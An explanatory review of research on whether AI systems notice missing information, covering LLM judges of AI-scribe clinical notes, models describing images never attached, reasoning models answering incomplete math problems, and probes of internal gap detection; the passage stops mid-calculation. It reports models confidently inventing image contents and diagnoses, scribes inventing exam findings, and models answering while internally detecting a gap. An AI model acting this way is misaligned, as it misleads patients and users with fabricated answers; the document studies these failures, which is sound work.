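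*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests models without supplying the original. The models reviewed answer keys, which are meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. Some keys contained a wrong answer and others lacked a right one. To find a missing answer, a model had to come up with it, which is closer to what experts do. Small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, found wrong answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. For a much stronger model, the ratio was only about 1.5.

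The researchers also measured false alarms, or how often the reviewer proposed the same corrections to keys that had nothing wrong with them. The stronger model was reliably better at finding wrong answers than its false-alarm rate would predict. It found missing answers no more often than that rate would predict when the key had an exact set of answers, and less often when the key was a list of synonyms. It suggested more additions than the small models did because it had a lower threshold, in signal detection terms, and not because it was better at telling which keys needed them.

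Because summaries rephrase their source, a missing fact cannot be found by matching lines. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes changing one fact in the source, leaving the summary alone, and measuring how much the change affects the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The model does not have to look for a gap. Suppose a source reports that a board approved $2 million, and the method changes this to $3 million and then to $5 million. A summary that mentions the $2 million should become much less probable, while one that leaves out the sum should be nearly as probable as before. A small change in probability is therefore a sign of an omission. But someone must first choose which fact to alter, which requires knowing which facts the summary should contain.

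## Clinical notes that leave facts out: whether an AI checker can tell

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. The draft might leave out an allergy the patient mentioned. A checker with the transcript can compare it with the note, but it can't match them line by line, as a checker could in AbsenceBench, because the note rephrases what people said. It also has to judge which missing facts belonged in the note. The usual automated checker is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

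The most detailed test of such judges comes from a team led by Sebastian Fox, a physician at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. The team has a commercial interest in the results because it recommends a method it designed, but it has released its prompts and most of its data. In August 2026 it published two papers, one on the errors scribes make and one on whether judges can detect them.

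### How often scribes leave facts out

Human reviewers mostly find that omissions are the most common error AI scribes make. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In one of these audits, the same reviewers found 54% for one commercial product and 83% for another, so the share depends a good deal on the product. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an independent comparison of six scribes, reports deleted words or omissions for all six.

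One exception is a scribe that uses video as well as sound to record which medicines a patient takes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that the scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only 10 of those errors were omissions. A medication history is expected to list each drug's name, strength and directions, which probably makes it harder to leave a fact out than in an ordinary note.

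Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes to produce 565 notes. AI models proposed possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the resulting advice without a diagnosis. In another, the doctor asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription without mentioning allergies. Scribes also invented facts, such as physical examination results for telephone consultations.

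Omissions made up only 23.1% of the verified errors, far below the share in the earlier audits. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in how reviewers count could explain the gap, and they show that the count depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. The same model upheld 9.3% of a sample of proposed errors when told to refute whatever it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. But omissions rose only from 22.3% to 28.2% of the upheld errors, so strictness alone does not explain the gap. The products may differ, or the models that proposed the errors may have missed many omissions. The results agree better when counted by note. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, and doctors in an earlier pilot reported an omission in 18% of theirs.

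### Building notes with a known gap

To measure how often an AI judge detects missing facts, researchers need notes with known gaps. Public collections pair mock consultations with clinicians' own notes, and researchers commonly score AI scribes by comparing their notes with the clinicians'. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox's team first checked 98 of these reference notes against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy.

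If scribes are graded against notes like these, one that left out the same allergy as the clinician would get full marks. The averages may be too high, since the auditor was a strict AI model and the British notes are brief by design, but even a few missing facts per note would make the notes unreliable for grading.

The team therefore built its own pairs of notes, mostly in this way:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that a complete note should contain. Other models check that the transcript supports each fact and that the fact matters.
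2. A model corrects the clinician's note against the transcript and the list. The result is the clean note.
3. A model finds every place where the clean note states a chosen fact.
4. A program deletes the fact, either everywhere or only from the main place that states it.
5. Models from two companies check that the intended statement has gone, that no other fact went with it, and that the note still reads naturally.

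The listing step seems reliable. In 27 consultations that the team wrote, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the writers' lists. Deleting a fact was harder because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. The final check rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, most often because some trace of it remained or the cut was noticeable.

The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the error is an omission, and in 202 it is a commission, meaning that the team added or altered a fact. The main tests used 293 of the omission pairs. The fact is gone entirely from the flawed copy in 150 of these, or about half. A fragment remains in 86, and the fact is still fully stated elsewhere in the copy in 57. Models also graded each fact, marking it critical if getting it wrong would plausibly change treatment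 or endanger the patient.

In one case, from a consultation that the team wrote, the transcript establishes a critical examination finding twice. The clean note also records it twice, in the examination section and in the impression, where the doctor interprets the evidence. The team made two flawed copies of the note. One omits both statements, and the other omits only the one in the examination section, so its impression relies on a finding that is missing from that section.

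### Strong on commissions, near chance on omissions

The team tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three two-way choices. They asked the judge either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. They asked for either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and used either one answer or eight combined. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with no reasoning tokens.

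The main measure is how often a judge rates the flawed note below its clean version, with half credit for a tie. The design that did best on omissions rated the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs and tied in another 41%, so its score was 0.43 + 0.41/2 ≈ 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across the eight designs, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for commissions and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The table shows four of the designs, with the share of individual notes each flagged.

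| What the judge checked and how it answered | Commission pairs | Omission pairs | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

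A hospital would have no clean version of the note to compare with, so the last two columns matter more in practice. A judge that flags 42.3% of notes with an omission is less useful when it also flags 32.1% of clean notes. In the case of the examination finding, the judge passed the clean note and both flawed copies.

The results for errors of commission hold up on outside data. The best design scored 0.827 on pairs of medical texts whose errors physicians had labelled in an unrelated project. The team found no comparable outside data for omissions, so those results depend on the team's own view of what a note should contain.

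The results also depend on the model. When the team gave two of the prompts to a Gemini model, the better prompt scored 0.683 on omissions and 0.961 on commissions. With that prompt, Gemini flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean notes, a modest ability that none of the eight GPT designs showed. Some of the improvement may have come from reasoning, which Google's system does not allow users to switch off completely. The gap between omissions and commissions remained large with both models.

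### Why rewording, voting and prompt search fell short

Asking the judge about completeness, using a score, and combining eight answers each raised the omission score by only a few hundredths. Asking about completeness made the judge flag more of both the flawed and the clean notes, while using a score made it flag fewer of both. In signal detection terms, these changes mostly moved the judge's threshold for flagging a note and did little to help it tell flawed notes from clean ones.

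One change of wording did better with the judge that Composo uses in its own products. The judge's instructions included the line "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting the line did not help, but adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The team had decided that a usable checker must wrongly flag no more than 10% of clean notes, so it counts this as a failure despite the gain.

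The team also tried GEPA, a program in which a model reads about a judge's mistakes, rewrites the judge's prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. The best rewrite for the ordinary judge raised its omission score by only 0.004 on consultations that GEPA had not used. Another rewrite, for a checker that looks up one fact at a time, gained 0.052 on the 20 consultations used to select it but lost 0.023 on 47 new ones. The gain on the first 20 came from 8 pairs that improved and 3 that got worse, a split that could easily happen by chance.

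The team's explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to check. If the note contains an invented drug, the judge can search the transcript for its name. If the note leaves out a drug, the judge has to go through the transcript and check whether each fact is in the note. The team links this to the idea that attention cannot represent a gap, but the explanation would hold for a human reader too. An early GEPA run produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one, but the judge couldn't write out the list because the search allowed it no reasoning tokens.

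### Listing the facts and checking each one

The team built a pipeline that checks for missing facts in separate steps. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance, leaving about 38 per consultation. A judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and a second check re-examines any that seem to be missing. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

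The last rule matters because averaging would hide a single omission. One missing fact out of 38 lowers a note's coverage by only 2.6 percentage points, and even clean notes covered only 95.3% of the listed facts on average. On 47 consultations set aside for testing, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Both wrongly flagged 2.1% of clean notes.

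On all 293 omission pairs, the pipeline flagged 24.6% of the flawed notes and 2.7% of the clean ones. It flagged the examination finding as missing from the copy that lacked both statements. Fox, who did not know which checker had produced which result, agreed that the note did not record the finding.

The team also took the listing prompt that GEPA had found and let the judge reason. This version does everything in one call and scores the note out of 10. They flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

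| | Pipeline | Single call with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |
| What the user gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The single call is cheaper, but its 36.9% depends on three runs, which would cost about $0.14. A single run caught 38.6% to 41.0% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% to 9.8% of clean notes. The pipeline's flags are easier to act on, since a doctor can quickly check whether a note mentions a clindamycin allergy but has to reread the whole note to see why the single call gave it a 9. Both methods still miss most notes with an omission.

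To find out why the pipeline works, the team gave the ordinary judge the same kind of fact list but still asked for a single score. On the 47 consultations, its omission score rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which judged each fact separately, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the improvement (0.064 of 0.216), and the separate judgments account for most of the rest. The 0.634 comes from a single run, so this split is approximate.

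### An existing method that found omissions and flagged everything

One of the team's comparison judges does better on omissions than on commissions. It follows the approach of RAGAS, a widely used open-source library for evaluating AI-written text. The team's simple version lists about 62 facts from each transcript and flags any note that does not fully cover them. Real notes almost never do, so it flagged 99.0% of notes with an omission and 98.7% of clean ones.

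The model's coverage score was much more informative than its flags, reaching 0.817 on omission pairs and 0.665 on commission pairs. The reversal makes sense because an invented fact doesn't reduce coverage of the real ones. With a better threshold, the same score would catch 20.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flag 10.0% of clean notes. The model could detect many omissions once it had a list to check, but the rule for flagging notes discarded that information. A clinic that used a coverage score would still need another judge to look for invented facts.

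This result also helps answer the objection that the pipeline might do well simply because it picks out facts by the same standard as the answer key. The pipeline lists facts from the transcript much as the team did when it built the test, and uses the same model to extract them. The RAGAS-style judge lists facts with different prompts and a different model, and its coverage score is about as good.

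The evidence from clinicians is weaker. The pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed on 35 notes, and Fox reviewed ten of these without knowing which verdict came from which. He agreed with the pipeline every time, but he had designed the study, and in six of the ten the pipeline had named exactly the fact that the team deleted. Fox also regraded ten facts that had triggered flags. He rated only one critical at first and six after seeing more context, though he thought all ten mattered clinically. An outside clinician has tested the grading scale, but nobody outside the team has reviewed the judges' verdicts.

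### What a reasoning budget changes

The eight main designs may understate what a judge can do, since many people let models reason before they answer. The team therefore reran several prompts on the same 47 consultations with a large reasoning budget.

| Prompt | Omission score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to check support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same request, with the pipeline's fact list | 0.634 | 0.699 |
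| Hand-written prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Listing prompt found by GEPA | 0.546 | 0.669 |

Reasoning closed nearly half the gap between the plain prompt's score and the simpler pipeline's 0.786, but it did little for the hand-written prompt. Even a judge with both the fact list and the reasoning budget scored below the pipeline, so extra computation doesn't seem to explain the pipeline's whole advantage. Scores on commissions also rose, though that result comes from only 20 pairs, and the gap between the two kinds of error remained.

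The table also shows that, with reasoning, the plain prompt ranks pairs as well as the listing prompt does (0.670 and 0.669). This weakens the team's argument that listing facts and then checking them is what works, which it based on the pipeline and the single call arriving at that method independently. The listing prompt's advantage was that it gave nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, which made "below 10" a workable rule. The team did not test whether the plain prompt would do the same with a reasoning budget. The case for listing therefore rests mainly on the pipeline and the RAGAS-style judge.

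### Facts that the note still states somewhere else

None of the checkers flagged the flawed copy whose impression still mentioned the examination finding, and this was typical. Of the 57 notes that still restated the omitted fact elsewhere, the pipeline flagged none and the single call flagged four (7.0%), close to its false-alarm rate.

A doctor might reply that such a note is not missing anything, because it states the fact elsewhere. The team responds that in 55 of the 61 such pairs it built, the restatement is under a different heading, so someone who goes straight to the examination section would not find it. This is a fair complaint about the note, but a checker that looks for the fact anywhere in the note is correct to mark it as present. Without these 57 notes, detection rises to about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single call. A test for misplaced facts would have to check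 whether each section contains what belongs in it, and the team suggests scoring sections separately.

The same problem affects the count of scribes' errors. The team examined 40 proposed omissions that its reviewing models had rejected, and 10 of them failed because the note stated the fact elsewhere.

### Real notes are incomplete in many places

The team also ran three checkers on 261 of the scribes' notes. Of these, 87 had a verified omission, and the reviewers had found no errors in the other 174.

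| Checker | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call with reasoning | 85.1% | 44.2% |

On the real notes, each checker flagged a much larger share of those with an omission than in the constructed test. False alarms also rose, about seven- or eightfold for the single call and the pipeline but only by half for the ordinary judge. Real notes tend to lack several facts, not just one as in the constructed test. The pipeline checked about as many facts per note as before but found twice as many absent, so some of its "false alarms" may be omissions that the strict reviewers had missed or rejected.

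The ordinary judge seems to miss fewer omissions here than it did on constructed notes, but the 87 notes contained 284 verified findings of all kinds, so it may have flagged many of the notes for an invention or a wrong dose rather than an omission. Only the pipeline's flags identify the missing fact. In 34 of the 45 notes that the pipeline flagged correctly, that fact appeared to match one the reviewers had verified, judging by shared words.

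The single call's threshold also stopped working, because only 56% of the notes without a verified error scored a perfect 10. When the team lowered the threshold to 8, the single call caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others. Both figures are better than the ordinary judge's, but the team chose the new threshold using the same notes. A clinic would need its own set of checked notes to choose a threshold. At the original threshold, the false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a setting that suits one product may not suit another.

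### How physicians compare

Fox's team compares the judges with physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. The team did not test human reviewers on its own notes. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not deal with the errors adequately. That leaves 5 to 7 physicians, or 25% to 35%, who did. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

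*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* takes this as a sign that the asymmetry is characteristic of machine judges. The evidence is thin, since four flawed drafts can't represent all omissions and commissions, and a study of 20 physicians could easily miss a moderate difference. The task also differed, because the physicians had no transcript to compare with the draft and had to know from experience what a good reply should include. In another study the paper cites, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. Physicians may well detect omissions and commissions more evenly than LLM judges do, but these results do not show that physicians are reliable.

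### Independent results on LLM judges

Dahlberg and colleagues (2026), whose work Fox's team summarizes, found a similar weakness when they edited clinical notes in three languages. A judge's scores changed about half as much after a deletion as after an alteration. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the study of answer keys, found the same asymmetry outside medicine.

In contrast, a study of mental health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues (2026) reported better results for omissions. The study used the F1 score, which tends to rise as errors become more common, as with the deleted lines in AbsenceBench. The result might therefore reflect the mix of errors as well as the judge's ability.

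*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, 2026) is the closest independent check on the omission results. It compared three models' verdicts on whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out important information with clinicians' judgments. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers. Adding worked examples and more detailed instructions made the models flag more answers but did not make them better at telling which were incomplete, as Fox's team also found. The study did not test commissions, so it supports the claim that judges are poor at finding omissions, but not that they are worse at omissions than at other errors.

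When a model and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the model cited missing advice about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Counting only matching verdicts would have credited the model with finding a gap it had missed.

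DeLucia and colleagues also tried checklists on one set of 540 answers. A model wrote a checklist for each question, using similar questions with clinicians' checklists as examples, and then that model or another checked the answer against it. The AUROC was 0.50 or 0.51 for all three models, no better than guessing. Fox's pipeline can take its list from the transcript, whereas these models had to generate a list of what a good answer should contain. Checking facts one by one seems to help when a source supplies the facts, but these results don't suggest that it replaces the experience needed to know what should be there.

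## Questions that arrive without the image or the fact they need

A checker with a transcript can look up what a clinical note should have mentioned. If someone asks an AI system about an X-ray but forgets to attach it, the system has no such record and can find the gap only by recognizing that the task requires an X-ray. Because an image is either attached or not, this should be one of the easier gaps to notice.

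### Questions about images nobody attached

In August 2025 OpenAI tested two of its models by deleting every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the older model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on this kind of problem. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, the company removed important content from some training requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The result shows that a model can learn to notice a missing image, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of gaps the model was not trained on. Every question in the test also lacked its image, so the 9% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would say a chart was missing when it was there.

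Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford got much worse results with a wider range of questions. In *Mirage*, they sent models 200 questions about images, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to licence plates, without attaching any images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage. They used GPT-5 as the judge and counted every response as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

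The descriptions were detailed and inconsistent. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd. In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, such as a brain scan or a photograph of a mole, 200 times per kind without attaching any image. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and melanoma was among the most common. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore get an alarming diagnosis.

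These rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models noticed missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through their APIs, which suggests that the apps have extra safeguards. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirages back. This line makes the test less fair because it is evidence that an image was attached, but it is still realistic, since software may record an attachment that never arrives.

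The Stanford average and OpenAI's 9% are not directly comparable because the questions and judging rules differed. The Stanford team also ran models with and without extended reasoning, while OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with reasoning.

### Why a model can do well without looking

Models often answer correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard image and video tests with the images and videos removed, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 43.8% of 1,042 questions about microscope images without seeing the images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Part of this is luck, because random guessing among five options would get 20% right. The rest must come from the wording of the questions, general knowledge, or test questions that the model had met in training.

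A small text-only model did even better. After training on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same collection. Asadi and colleagues suspect that large models learn a similar shortcut. In training, a model gets an image, a question and the right answer, and if the question alone is enough to predict the answer, training does little to teach the model to use the image.

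The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, with reasons. Its accuracy fell in most categories. If the model had already detected that the image was missing and was guessing without saying so, being told should have made little difference. The drop therefore suggests that GPT-5.1 had been answering as if it had an image. This evidence is indirect, though, because asking for a guess or for reasons could also have changed how the model answered.

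A model may also ignore an image it is given. Its answer alone can't reveal this, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image.

### A sum with a number deleted

A missing fact in a text is harder to notice than a missing image, because the question may look complete. In one school sum from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres. How far does he run in a week? The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres.

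If we delete the length of a sprint from the question, that length becomes a missing premise. The answer is then 9L, where L is the length in metres, so it is 540 metres if L is 60 and 900 metres if L is 100.

To handle the sum well, a model must suspect that something is wrong with the question, name the missing fact (the length of a sprint), and act on this by declining to answer, asking for the length, or giving the answer as 9L. A model could do the first two without the third if it wrote that the length is missing, but then assumed 100 metres and answered 900.

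*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible responses from best to worst: asking for the missing fact, giving a formula, declining, stating an assumption, and silently inventing a number. It penalizes the last two. That seems harsh on a stated assumption, since a reader can easily correct "assuming each sprint is 100 metres" but has no such chance with a silently invented number.

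Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 school math problems and counted how often models declined to answer or asked for more information. They also gave the models the complete problems. The table shows some of the results, with the average response length in tokens.

| Model | Abstained, number missing | Abstained, sum complete | Tokens, number missing | Tokens, sum complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
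| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0% | 0.5% | 219 | 246 |
| o1, with reasoning | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |
| DeepSeek R1, with reasoning | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| s1.1-32B, with reasoning | 16.0% | 0.2% | 5,024 | 1,896 |

The false-alarm rates are close to zero, so these models were not abstaining at random, but they often failed to abstain when they should have. The most informative comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and s1.1-32B, which is the same model with additional training in reasoning. After that training, it wrote more than 20 times as much about the defective sums and abstained about a third as often.

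### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test from researchers at Meta, found the same effect. It contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary fact, such as a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Others have a false premise, no known answer, or an answer that depends on personal opinion. The test also includes answerable questions, to identify models that abstain too readily.

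Making models larger had almost no effect on how often they abstained when they should. Reasoning training lowered this rate by 24% on average in the two pairs of models compared, one of which was Qwen2.5-32B and s1.1. The rate fell even in maths and science, where developers most often train reasoning. Letting s1.1 reason for longer helped it solve more of the answerable problems, but its abstention on the unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse.

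Reasoning does not always have this effect. In Fan and colleagues' test, o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o, and Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied o1's reasoning effort. In OpenAI's own run of AbstentionBench, GPT-5 with reasoning abstained on 53% of the questions that called for it, compared with 44% for o3. That gain is modest compared with the drop from 87% to 9% in confident answers about missing charts. GPT-5's training on incomplete requests seems to have helped much more with missing images than with the broader mix of questions in AbstentionBench, though many of those questions do not involve a missing fact.

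### Doubting the question and answering it anyway

Reasoning models often write that a problem may be unsolvable, then answer it anyway. Fan and colleagues divided the models' reasoning into steps and had GPT-4o check each one for doubt about whether the problem could be solved. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly used a language model to judge whether the reasoning identified missing information. The last two rows of the table show their results for models they trained on questions with missing premises.

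| Model | Doubted the question or detected the gap | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on DeepSeek R1's responses | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, after missing-premise training | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen-14B version of DeepSeek R1, after missing-premise training | 64.7% | 52.7% |

On average, DeepSeek R1 first expressed doubt about the question around the second step of its reasoning, then continued for about 50 more steps. It reread the question, proposed assumptions, and questioned them again. In at least four out of five cases where it expressed doubt, it did not decline to answer.

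A suspicion rate of 100% would mean little if the model also doubted complete sums, and Fan and colleagues do not report how often that happened. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they caught more of the unanswerable questions but also wrongly counted more of the answerable ones, particularly with s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Still, DeepSeek R1's doubts were more than a habit of style, since it used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response when a number was missing and about 4 times when the sum was complete.

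More recent work also finds that the doubt a model expresses is a poor guide to what it does. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models with and without reasoning on questions about images and videos that did not contain the necessary information. The amount of doubt a reasoning version expressed did not predict how much more it abstained than the version without reasoning. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed the most doubt but turned the least of it into abstention.

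### Naming the one fact that would help

A model may suspect that a problem is incomplete without being able to tell what it lacks. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested this second ability with problems that a single additional fact would solve. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has left. If y is the number left, x₀ the number she started with and x₁ the number she ate, then:

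y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The right question is how many eggs Janet started with. Asking for x₁ would be useless because the problem already gives it. A program can find the right question by working backwards from y, listing what it needs to calculate y and checking whether each item is known. If an item is unknown, the program checks whether it can calculate that item from others, and so on. Harder problems require more of these steps.

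The models had to choose the right question from a list. The best ones picked it more than 90% of the time in school maths, but with a plain prompt none reached 50% in logic or planning. A logic problem might contain dozens of rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the model had to find the fact that would settle whether Alice had some other trait. The planning problems involved rearranging stacks of blocks when part of the starting arrangement was unknown.

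Some of the difference comes from the length of the lists. The maths problems had an average of 3.5 variables to choose from, the logic problems 38 and the planning problems 46. When Li and colleagues counted only the logic problems whose complete versions a model could solve, its score for choosing the question hardly changed, so an inability to do the logic doesn't alone explain the failures. In planning, the same restriction usually raised scores, so at least part of the difficulty there was in solving the problem.

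All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. The test also makes it easier to name the missing fact than it would be in practice. The model gets a list of possible questions, which hints that something may be missing and includes the right question. A tutor whose pupil leaves out the number of eggs has to notice the gap and think of the question without a list.

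### Do models overlook the gap or answer in spite of it?

The two main explanations for these failures are that models don't detect the missing information, or that they detect it and answer anyway because their training has rewarded answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the related argument that a model can score higher on tests by guessing than by admitting uncertainty.

The best evidence that models detect gaps they don't act on comes from measurements of their internal activity. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models maths problems, some of them unanswerable, and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was lacking. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell answerable problems from unanswerable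 ones using the numbers inside a model as it works. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models.

The probe shows that a model's internal state contains information about the gap, but not that the model uses it. The probe may partly be detecting doubts the model has already written down, since its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. It could also have learned to recognize the wording of altered problems.

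A second experiment, by Liu and colleagues, is more persuasive. They monitored these internal signals and steered the model towards abstaining when the signals indicated that a problem was unanswerable. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. If the model's internal state had not distinguished the two kinds of problem, steering it to abstain should have reduced its accuracy far more. Kirichenko and colleagues got a similar result more simply, with a prompt that described when to abstain. Models then abstained more often, but not on many more answerable questions.

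Training could explain why models don't act on the gap by default. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, training Qwen3-8B only on problems with definite answers lowered its score for handling missing premises from 22.8 to 8.7.

Models also fail by not detecting the gap at all, and Gu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with cases where a model detects the gap but answers anyway. If every abstention followed a detection, then out of 100 incomplete questions their trained Qwen3 model declined 64, detected the gap in another 14 but answered anyway, and missed the gap in the remaining 22. Missing the gap had become the more common failure for this model. Gu and colleagues then trained models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. These models abstained in nearly every case where they detected a gap, but a model can't abstain because of a gap it has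 missed.

Models seem to have more trouble detecting a problem when nothing in the text signals it. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests how AI agents plan tasks, found that models handled contradictory requirements far better than missing information. Both halves of a contradiction are in the text, so a model can compare them. All sixteen models in *TRAPSBench*, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, abstained more often when the wording made a question impossible than when the picture or video lacked the answer, typically about four times as often. This fits the results from AbsenceBench and the clinical notes, where models found added material much more easily than deletions. But *TRAPSBench* measured abstention, so its figures can't separate gaps the models missed from gaps they noticed but ignored.

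A model that reliably detects a missing fact can stop reporting it if the question supplies something to fill the gap. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes an arithmetic problem in which Jones sells 14 items at an unstated price. When the researchers added that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that it could not determine the total. When they instead added "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it answered $42.

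$42 is correct if the person asking has the right to set the price. The models made a clearer mistake with questions about a written passage, sometimes claiming that the passage stated the invented figure when only the question did. If a doctor asking about a patient's record mistakenly mentions a dose that isn't in it, the model could therefore cite the record as the source of the dose.

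## Diagnosis by asking: whether a model requests the facts a patient has not given

A patient who says only that their stomach hurts has left out hundreds of facts, most of which don't matter, whereas a school arithmetic problem with a deleted number lacks only one. The clinician has to decide which facts to ask for and when to stop asking.

### What a question is worth

In decision theory, the value of a question is the expected improvement in the decision once the clinician knows the answer, minus the cost of asking. Suppose a patient's stomach pain is either indigestion (80%) or gallstones (20%), and the doctor can send the patient home or order a scan. Sending home a patient with gallstones does 100 units of harm, scanning a patient with indigestion wastes 20 units, and the right choice costs nothing. If the doctor asks nothing, the expected losses are:

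Send home: 0.2 × 100 = 20

Scan: 0.8 × 20 = 16

The doctor should therefore order the scan. Now suppose the doctor can ask whether the pain is under the right ribs, and that 80% of patients with gallstones and 10% of those with indigestion would say yes:

P(gallstones | yes) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) ≈ 0.67

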